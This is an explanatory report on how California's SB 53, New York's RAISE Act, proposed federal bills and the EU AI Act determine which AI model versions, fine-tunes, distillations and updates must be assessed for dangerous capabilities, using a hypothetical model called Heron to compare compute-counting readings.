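# Which AI model versions and derivatives must be assessed for dangerous capabilities under laws and company safety frameworks

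## Model versions, derivatives and the parts of an assessment rule

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous capabilities, mainly the ability to carry out cyberattacks, automate AI research, or help someone make a biological weapon. California and the European Union have written parts of this practice into law, and about a dozen companies have published their own safety frameworks.

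These rules apply to "a model", but developers change a model many times before and after release, and outsiders can change it too once they can download it. An altered version may be more dangerous than the last one tested, or it may not be meaningfully different. Testing every version in full would be impractical, so each rule has to specify which versions must be assessed.

### One model and its versions

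Heron is an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters. Its developer starts with pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as feeding a model huge amounts of varied data to give it broad knowledge. Heron's data comes to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run lasts months, and the engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, can be loaded and run, so the developer has dozens of working versions of Heron by the end of pre-training.

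In the next stage, post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), trains it to prefer some answers to others, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt determines how its weights change. This stage tends to branch into several versions. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, post-trained each base model into both an "Instruct" version that follows instructions and a "Think" version that reasons at length before answering. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that failed runs, trial settings and other experiments that never became products took 82% of the project's chip time.

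The developer releases one post-trained checkpoint under the name Heron. Three months later it releases Heron Mini, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Heron, meaning that it was trained to imitate Heron's outputs. The developer then makes a point update, Heron 1.1, by resuming reinforcement learning from Heron's released weights, and replaces the old weights with the new ones in the same product. Point updates can be very close together. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' live sessions in cycles of about five hours, so it can ship several checkpoints in one day under one name. Before each swap, it runs tests to make sure the new checkpoint isn't noticeably worse.

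Six months after release, Heron's developer lets anyone download the weights, which makes Heron an open-weight model. Other people then also make versions of it. A software company fine-tunes it on legal documents. A hobbyist compresses it by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Someone else creates a merge by averaging Heron's weights with those of the legal fine-tune, hoping to get some of the strengths of both. All three versions are derivatives of Heron, as is Heron Mini.

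Near the first anniversary, the original developer connects Heron 1.1 to a web browser and a command line and raises its reasoning limit from one minute to one hour per task. This is a system update. It changes none of the weights, so an assessor who looked only at new weight files would find nothing to assess.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) name distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model", that is, to say where one model stops and another begins.

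### Training compute

Both California and the EU sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more. For Heron's pre-training, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

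The rule fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the right figure is the number of active parameters, which is how *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines the term. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. In the Commission's example, a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30%.

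Post-training used to add very little to a model's total training compute. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that an early effort to make models follow instructions used about 65 petaflop/s-days of post-training, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) For the larger Olmo 3 model, Morrison and colleagues report 1.12 million chip-hours for the shared base, about 7,000 more for the Instruct version and about 97,000 more for the Think version. Post-training therefore added less than 1% for Instruct and roughly 9% for Think, the reasoning version. Chip-hours are a loose guide to FLOP here, because the chips that updated the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for the model to finish its attempts. By February 2026, post-training could use more compute than pre-training the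 base model, as Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5*.

Compute for reinforcement learning is calculated differently because the model must generate attempts, called rollouts, before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8 operations per parameter for each rollout token, which matches 2 for the forward pass that generates the token plus the usual 6 for training on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses 10 because it includes another forward pass through a reference copy of the model.

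Suppose Heron's reinforcement learning uses 3 trillion rollout tokens. At 8 operations per parameter for each token, that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Heron's base model is below the threshold, but the released Heron is above it. SB 53 prescribes no formula for counting operations, so the checkpoint at which Heron crosses the threshold during post-training could come after 2.5 trillion rollout tokens, counting 8 operations, or after 2 trillion, counting 10.

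The European Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate non-public training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes compute used for evaluations, for training separate scoring models, and for experiments that helped only by informing staff. This would presumably exclude a good part of Olmo 3's 82%. Compute used to train the parent model in a distillation is also excluded.

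That last exclusion can keep Heron Mini below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes a model to belong in its top risk class. If Heron Mini trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by Heron, the training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the tokens took about 5 × 10^24. Heron Mini, counted as a model of its own, therefore comes to roughly 6 × 10^24, although it owes most of its capabilities to a parent that used seventeen times as much.

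The compute used to make the other derivatives varies even more. Fine-tuning Heron on 10 billion tokens of legal text uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.03% of the compute used to train the original. Quantising a finished model takes almost no compute, and adding new tools takes no training compute at all. At the other extreme, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer*, 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training. "Fine-tune" is a poor description of that much training, but Composer 2.5 is legally and technically in the same category as a hobbyist's afternoon project, because both were made by further training another company's weights.

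The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet determine the capabilities the rules are really about.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or make a decision. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks and found such thresholds in nine. The paper quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and requires them during development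 for a model that reaches "Critical".

Suppose someone reports that Heron has crossed "High". The report could refer to a late checkpoint that only employees have used, the released model, or the released model with its refusals switched off. Heron 1.1 might cross the threshold only when it has the command line. Or only the merge might have crossed it, in which case the original developer may never have seen the version in question. The required safeguards, and who must provide them, differ in each case.

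In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and commentators disagreed about whether it was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, traced part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions. Some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The organisations received a much stronger version, so both sides could be right about the version they had in mind.

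The UK's AI Security Institute also got different results from two versions of Mythos Preview. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version it tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, which The Decoder reports also went to Anthropic's partners, finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes a more telling result from the institute. The newer checkpoint also solved a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If a threshold had been set at completing both test networks, the first version would not have crossed it, but the newer checkpoint would have, about a month later and under the same name.

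### The four parts of a rule

Any rule about assessing models must specify which object it covers, what triggers an assessment, who is responsible for the assessment, and when it is due. A hypothetical rule might read, "Developers must test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it." Here the object is each new frontier model, the trigger is a planned release, the responsible party is the developer, and the deadline is the release.

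The rule works well for Heron on launch day but becomes less reliable soon after. Whether it covers Heron 1.1 depends on what "new" means. Checkpoints that the developer uses only in-house never trigger it, however capable they are. The firm that made the legal fine-tune added 0.03% of the compute, so it may not count as a "developer" of a frontier model. If it doesn't, the original company could reasonably say that it didn't build the fine-tune either. The browser and the command line are added after the deadline and involve no new model.

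A rule's trigger and deadline are easy to confuse because in many rules both are the model's release, but they can differ. Under the EU rules, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The trigger is the company learning this, so the two weeks may start before training does.

Triggers also differ in how easy they are to detect. A release date or a FLOP count is easy to check. A rise in dangerous capability is the better trigger in principle, but detecting it requires the testing that the trigger is supposed to set off. Rules that rely on capability therefore need an early sign that is easier to check, such as a quick benchmark or an amount of added compute, and their reliability depends on how well that sign tracks dangerous capability.

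### Binding and voluntary rules

SB 53 is a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the state's Attorney General can sue those who break it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, there was no federal equivalent, though New York had passed a similar law. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines on the Act do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them carries some risk. The code of practice sets out specific measures for meeting the Act's duties.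 Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises, the first in September 2023. California's SB 53 now requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework, including its own capability thresholds, and to follow it. A developer that skips an assessment its framework promises can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still decides what the framework promises, and may change it as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

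## California's SB 53: training compute and substantially modified models

Five short definitions determine whether SB 53 applies to a particular model version. Two of them are hard to reconcile, so a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model may or may not have duties under the law, depending on how a court would read the two together.

### The definitions

The text of the Act archived by AGORA defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Heron easily meets this definition, but a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins probably wouldn't, however much compute was used to train it.

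SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person (in practice, a company) who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model specification. Because intention counts, Heron's developer was a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training if it already planned the reinforcement learning that took Heron past 10^26. If it originally meant to stop at the base model's 9 × 10^25, it presumably became one when it changed its mind. An outsider would struggle to tell these cases apart.

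A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with companies under common control with it, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Revenue from any business counts. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that criticized the bill while it was before the Legislature, cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The post also objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when the company behind it is small, which seems right if the law is about what models can do.

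Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. Publishing Heron's weights and selling access to Heron through a website are both deployment. Access doesn't count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is for the third party to help develop or evaluate the model. Heron's developer could therefore lend an unreleased checkpoint to a government testing institute without deploying Heron, but lending it to fifty banks so that they can look for flaws in their own software would probably be deployment, even though the public can't use it. A beta test with paying customers, whose feedback goes into the next round of training, could be argued either way, because it's unclear which purpose is primary.

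### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

What goes into the report depends on revenue. Every frontier developer owes some basic facts: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own framework. Either can put all this in a model card or system card, the documents that companies already publish with new models. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model with five times the threshold compute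 and publish nothing about its dangers. (It would still have to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.)

The Act requires a large developer to carry out only the assessments it commits to in its own framework. It doesn't directly require anyone to test a given version. If the framework allows the developer to pass Heron 1.1 after a quick comparison with Heron, the report has to summarise that comparison.

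The Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, section 22757.12(a)(6) requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each of these companies in effect sets its own definition. Smaller frontier developers must also produce a report for a substantially modified model, but because they have no duty to write a framework, they do not have to tell anyone how they interpret the term.

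Some cases are hard to settle from the Act's wording alone. Heron 1.1 has new weights after more reinforcement learning, and a developer could reasonably call that a substantial modification or not, depending on how much training it did and what changed. Connecting Heron 1.1 to a command line changes no weights. The Act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include attached tools, but a company could just as well say that the model is the same and only the tools are new.

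The Act also doesn't specify which earlier version a modified model should be compared with. Suppose the developer releases a slightly better Heron every week, and no single week's change is substantial. After a year, the model may be very different from the one in the last transparency report. If the "existing frontier model" is the previous week's version, the developer never has to publish a new report, but if it is the last version the developer reported on, a new report is required once the accumulated changes are substantial. A company's framework could specify which version to use.

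Out of Control raised a different worry, that the original developer might owe a new report when an unrelated person modifies its model. With open weights, the developer may never learn who modified it. The post proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the final Act doesn't contain one. The worry still looks overstated, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys something, and Heron's developer does not deploy a stranger's fine-tune. However, a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model might owe a report when it substantially modifies and deploys a rival's model. This is because the report is due for a modified version of "an existing frontier model", whereas the framework provision refers to the developer's own models ("its frontier models").

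### Whose compute counts

It is harder to determine whether a company that isn't already a frontier developer can become one by building on another company's model. The company's own training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations, while the base model's training, or the two combined, exceeds that number.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that the statute seems to count the base model's compute. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, even though its business isn't advancing AI. Airbnb might also be unable to tell whether it had become one, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. Even on Curl's reading, Airbnb might fall outside the definition for a reason he doesn't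 discuss. A frontier model must be a foundation model, and a model that Airbnb had narrowed to answering questions about bookings might no longer count as "designed for generality of output".

Out of Control takes the opposite view, that the person who trained the model must be the person who used the 10^26 operations, "not someone else". On this reading, a large company can stay outside the Act by licensing someone else's base model and customising it, and the post predicts that most large companies will do so.

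The text gives some support to both readings, but the cumulative one is much stronger for deciding whether a *model* is a frontier model. The definition is based on how much compute went into the model, and it includes "the original training run" without specifying whose. It also mentions modifications to a "preceding" foundation model, which would be a natural way to describe another company's model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the threshold as cumulative.

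But the duties fall on developers, and the definition of a frontier developer adds a reference to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads weights didn't use the compute that produced them. If everyone who trained a frontier model were automatically a frontier developer, those words would seem redundant, and courts prefer readings that give every phrase some effect.

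A supporter of the cumulative reading has two replies. A reader made the first in a comment under the Out of Control post, pointing to the clause about the original training run and asking why it wouldn't apply to someone who is fine-tuning. The developer definition does refer back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and the counting rule is arguably one of them. The second reply is that the extra words about the person's compute may be left over from an earlier bill, in which case it would be a mistake to read much into them. As Out of Control quotes that bill, a developer was someone who had trained "a foundation model" with the required compute, so the words were needed to set the threshold. The final Act instead uses "frontier model", which already contains the threshold.

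Even so, the own-compute reading seems better for the definition of a developer. It follows the ordinary meaning of "the person has used". It also fits the Legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and its instruction that the definition should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier". But if compute is counted cumulatively for models, this reading can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer.

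Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it. Company B downloads the weights and adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model's training totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. On the cumulative reading, B is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. On the own-compute reading, neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. No one then has to publish a report, write a framework or report a safety incident, because the Act places these duties on frontier developers.

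The table applies both readings to this case and to three others.

| Case | Total compute | Frontier developer, cumulative reading | Frontier developer, own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains with 8 × 10^25; B adds 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | B | Nobody |
| A trains with 8 × 10^25 and later adds 3 × 10^25 itself | 1.1 × 10^26 | A | A |
| A trains with 8 × 10^25; B adds 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | B | B |
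| Heron's developer uses 1.02 × 10^26; a legal software firm adds 3 × 10^22 | About 1.02 × 10^26 | Both | Heron's developer only |

The last row is the strongest reason to doubt the cumulative reading. The Act sets no minimum for the compute a person must add, so under that reading, anyone who fine-tunes a base model that has passed 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. A hobbyist who trained Heron for an afternoon and posted the result online would have to publish a transparency report. The phrase "other material modifications" might imply that trivial fine-tuning doesn't count, but it sets no numerical threshold.

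The own-compute reading has the opposite problem. B could add 9 × 10^25 operations to A's model, more than A itself used, and still have no duties. A third company could then do the same to B's model. Curl is concerned that companies such as Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could deploy models at or near the frontier with little oversight. The choice of reading matters less for companies that do a larger share of the training. Cursor accounted for 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5. At that share, its own training passes 10^26 operations when the total reaches about 1.18 × 10^26, so the two readings give different results only for totals between 10^26 and that figure. For a company whose share is 5%, they give different results up to a total of 2 × 10^27.

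The drafters seem to have given little thought to models modified by a chain of companies. Suppose company A trains a model using 6 × 10^25 operations, company B modifies it using another 3 × 10^25, and company C modifies B's version using another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the counting rule covers the original run and the modifications "the developer" applies. If "the developer" means C, B's operations are not counted, and the total for C's model is only 8 × 10^25.

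### Distillation

Heron Mini, the small model distilled from Heron, would exceed 10^26 operations only if Heron's 1.02 × 10^26 operations counted toward its total, and SB 53 doesn't expressly count them. The Act also has no rule on whether generating training data counts as training compute, but Heron Mini's total is far below 10^26 even with that compute included.

It is a stretch to bring distilled models under the law by calling distillation a "material modification" of a preceding model, because distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a separate student. The argument works much better when the developer cuts layers out of the large model and retrains what remains. The small model then starts from the large model's weights, so the large model's training looks like part of the small model's "original training run". The law could therefore cover one small model but not another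 with similar abilities because of how their developer initialised them.

Heron's developer is a frontier developer because of Heron, but that status alone doesn't require it to publish a transparency report for Heron Mini. The report is due for frontier models and substantially modified versions of them, and Heron Mini is not a frontier model. The developer could treat it as a modified version of Heron and report on it anyway, but the law's wording doesn't clearly require that.

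Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Otherwise, a developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled one with frontier capabilities that falls outside the reporting rule. He concedes that this blurs the line between one model and another, and that an outside company would find a teacher's compute as hard to learn as Qwen's. Models also learn from other models' outputs to varying degrees. A student trained entirely on Heron's answers is clearly distilled, but a new model whose training data includes 1% of text written by Heron is much less so, and adding all of Heron's compute to its total would be absurd. A workable rule would need a minimum share of training data from the other model, or some test of purpose.

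### What SB 1047 would have done

California's Legislature had already passed a bill with explicit rules for derivatives, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that much fine-tuning would have become the new model's developer and taken on the duties.

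Below that threshold, the altered model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. The category included plain copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning. The bill's definition of a post-training modification expressly covered giving a model tools and removing its safeguards, so Heron with a command line would have been a derivative whether or not its weights had changed.

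The original developer had to plan for derivatives before training began, but didn't have to test every one that others made. It needed a written testing procedure for evaluating whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk, including a detailed account of how the tests dealt with later modifications. Before using or releasing the model or a derivative, it had to assess whether the covered model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care that derivatives wouldn't. This is a sensible way to handle open weights, because the developer can try fine-tuning the model before anyone else can.

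The final version of SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheaper fine-tunes, which are nearly all of them. The June 2024 version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had only the compute limit. The drafters probably meant to add the $10 million condition only to the definition of a covered model and added it to the definition of a derivative by mistake.

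SB 1047 might not have solved the A/B case either. Its fine-tuning rule applied only to fine-tuning a *covered* model, and A's model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, wasn't covered. B would have had duties only if the 10^26 test for ordinary training added A's compute to B's, and the bill was as unclear about that as SB 53 is. The fine-tuning threshold would have handled the other problem well, because it would have put no duties on the legal software firm or the hobbyist and kept Heron's developer responsible. SB 1047 had no special rule for distillation. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model, which distillation doesn't do.

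### New York's RAISE Act

New York wrote a distillation rule and then removed it. Under the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This avoided the problem of adding up the teacher's compute, because the teacher only had to be a frontier model. Heron Mini might have qualified, depending on what its 6 × 10^24 operations cost.

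Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53 and omits the distillation route. Its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are nearly word for word California's, so they have the same A/B problem. It also leaves each large developer to explain "substantially modified" in its framework, as SB 53 does. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

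One difference is that the amended act authorises a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to adopt implementing rules. The office could specify how a company should count the compute used to train another developer's base model, or what makes a modification substantial. It is more doubtful that the office could bring back distillation by rule, since the legislature took it out.

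### Federal bills

Three federal proposals from 2026 are relevant to these definitions, and at least two of them keep California's compute threshold. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but excludes developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which would exempt hobbyists however the definitions are read. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce set criteria for when a modification is "substantial" or "material", instead of leaving companies to write their own.

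Under the draft, modifications could trigger outside audits as well as disclosure. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, and the government could order an extra audit after a substantial modification. Auditors might also have to supplement an earlier report if a major change or an unexpected capability cast doubt on it. Unusually, this last provision could apply to a model whose weights hadn't changed, if someone discovered that it could do more than the auditors had thought. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be among the most affected.

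Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same counting rule as SB 53, except that the developer adds in any other "substantial" modification rather than any other "material" one. Its definition of a frontier developer differs more, covering an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. It omits SB 53's phrase about what the person has used or intends to use. That phrase is the main support for the own-compute reading, so B would have a weaker case for being exempt under the bill, though it could still argue that the quantity means the entity's own computing power.

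The bill also sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the large tier requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures, and the very large tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. A bank or a retailer would no longer be put in the same class as a leading AI company because of high revenue alone.

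The third proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), registered independent evaluators would periodically assess a company and its frontier models. These assessments would cover an updated model whether or not its developer considered the update substantial, though perhaps months after release. Press coverage has mostly been about when the government could stop a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the government could block release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Those figures match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill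 undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

### California's review of the definitions

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review three of the Act's definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) and recommend any changes they need, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This requirement does not cover the terms "substantially modified" or "deploy". The Department collected public comments through an online form until the end of May 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's register entry for the recommendations, showed no filing as of August 2026.

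The Act gives the Department five things to take into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must match a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.
3. Whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the Act will cover them.
4. How simple it is to work out who and what the Act covers.
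5. Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth criteria favour counting only a company's own compute, which it knows and can plan. A company fine-tuning Qwen can't calculate cumulative compute without a figure from Alibaba. The fifth criterion doesn't favour either reading much, since outsiders can rarely check a company's compute. All three weigh against adding a teacher's compute to a distilled model's total. But the Department must also make the definition of a frontier model fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a rule that excludes B's model or a highly capable distilled one fits them poorly.

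Curl proposes a compromise: count all the compute in a model, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. The law would have to define a substantial AI business, and a well-funded start-up with one important model and few customers would be hard to classify. Another option, adapted from SB 1047, would make a company a frontier developer if the finished model's total compute passed 10^26 operations and the company itself had added at least some fixed amount. If that amount were 3 × 10^25, the rule would cover B and exempt the legal software firm, although B could avoid it by stopping at 2.9 × 10^25.

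Curl writes that the Department "can update" the definition, but the Act only lets it recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly committee's analysis lists removing that power among the changes made to address opponents' objections. Changing such definitions would now require a new statute.

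## The EU AI Act: changes a provider makes to its own model

In the European Commission's view, Heron 1.1 is the same model as Heron, because any later change a provider makes to its own model is part of that model. The Commission expects the provider to keep assessing the model for as long as it exists, whereas California requires a new report when a model is new or substantially modified. How much assessment a particular update needs in the EU depends mostly on the EU's code of practice, which sets triggers for assessment and allows some exceptions.

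### The lifecycle rule

Under the AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk should assess and mitigate those risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain what that lifecycle includes. It begins at the start of the "large pre-training run" (paragraph 23), which footnote 5 defines as the "foundational training run" that the provider conducts "on a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities". Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning or other post-training may follow. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models", whether it happens before or after release.

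Heron's lifecycle therefore began on the first day of pre-training, and every checkpoint, post-trained version and point update that its developer makes from that run counts as the same model. Paragraph 23 sets no limit on how far the model may change. If the developer later used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, more than five times the compute used in pre-training, and sold the result as Heron 2, it would still be the same model.

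The main risk duties apply whether or not a model is new, so a provider still has them when it calls a release an update. Under paragraph 24, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously. It can combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Some duties, however, depend on a model's first release. The Act defines placing a model on the market as *first* making it available in the EU, so this happens only once for each model. A rule that requires an assessment before that point covers Heron's launch, but something else would have to trigger an assessment of a much stronger Heron 2.

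Added compute can move a model into the systemic-risk class, so a provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must track its compute through the model's whole lifecycle. For example, if a model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and its provider plans another 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25. The provider must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, even though the update alone is well below the threshold. A provider can also argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the systemic-risk class, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they might after a major update.

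The lifecycle rule favours providers of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and paragraph 109 applies this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in late 2026 therefore seems to get the later deadline if its provider built it from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market in June 2025, even if the new version is far more capable.

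### Shared and borrowed pre-training runs

Suppose Heron's developer turns the same base model into two products, a general assistant and a tool that searches software for security flaws. The products share a pre-training run, so under paragraph 23 they are one model. The risk is that the developer will test only the assistant and apply the result to both.

The code of practice largely prevents this for companies that follow it. In the glossary of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. Versions can differ in their tools as well as their weights. The security tool is probably Heron's most advanced version for cyberattacks, so the developer would have to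 test it too.

It is less clear whether a distilled model is separate from its parent. If Heron Mini's developer trained it from scratch, that looks like its own foundational run, which would make it a separate model below the compute threshold. But paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop "a model", and the compute rules allow for a parent that "coincides with the concerned model". On that reading, Heron Mini is a version of Heron, and the systemic-risk duties cover it regardless of its own compute. The first reading seems better for a distilled model trained from scratch, because the Commission tells providers to leave out the parent's compute, which would achieve little if distilled models always shared their parent's legal status.

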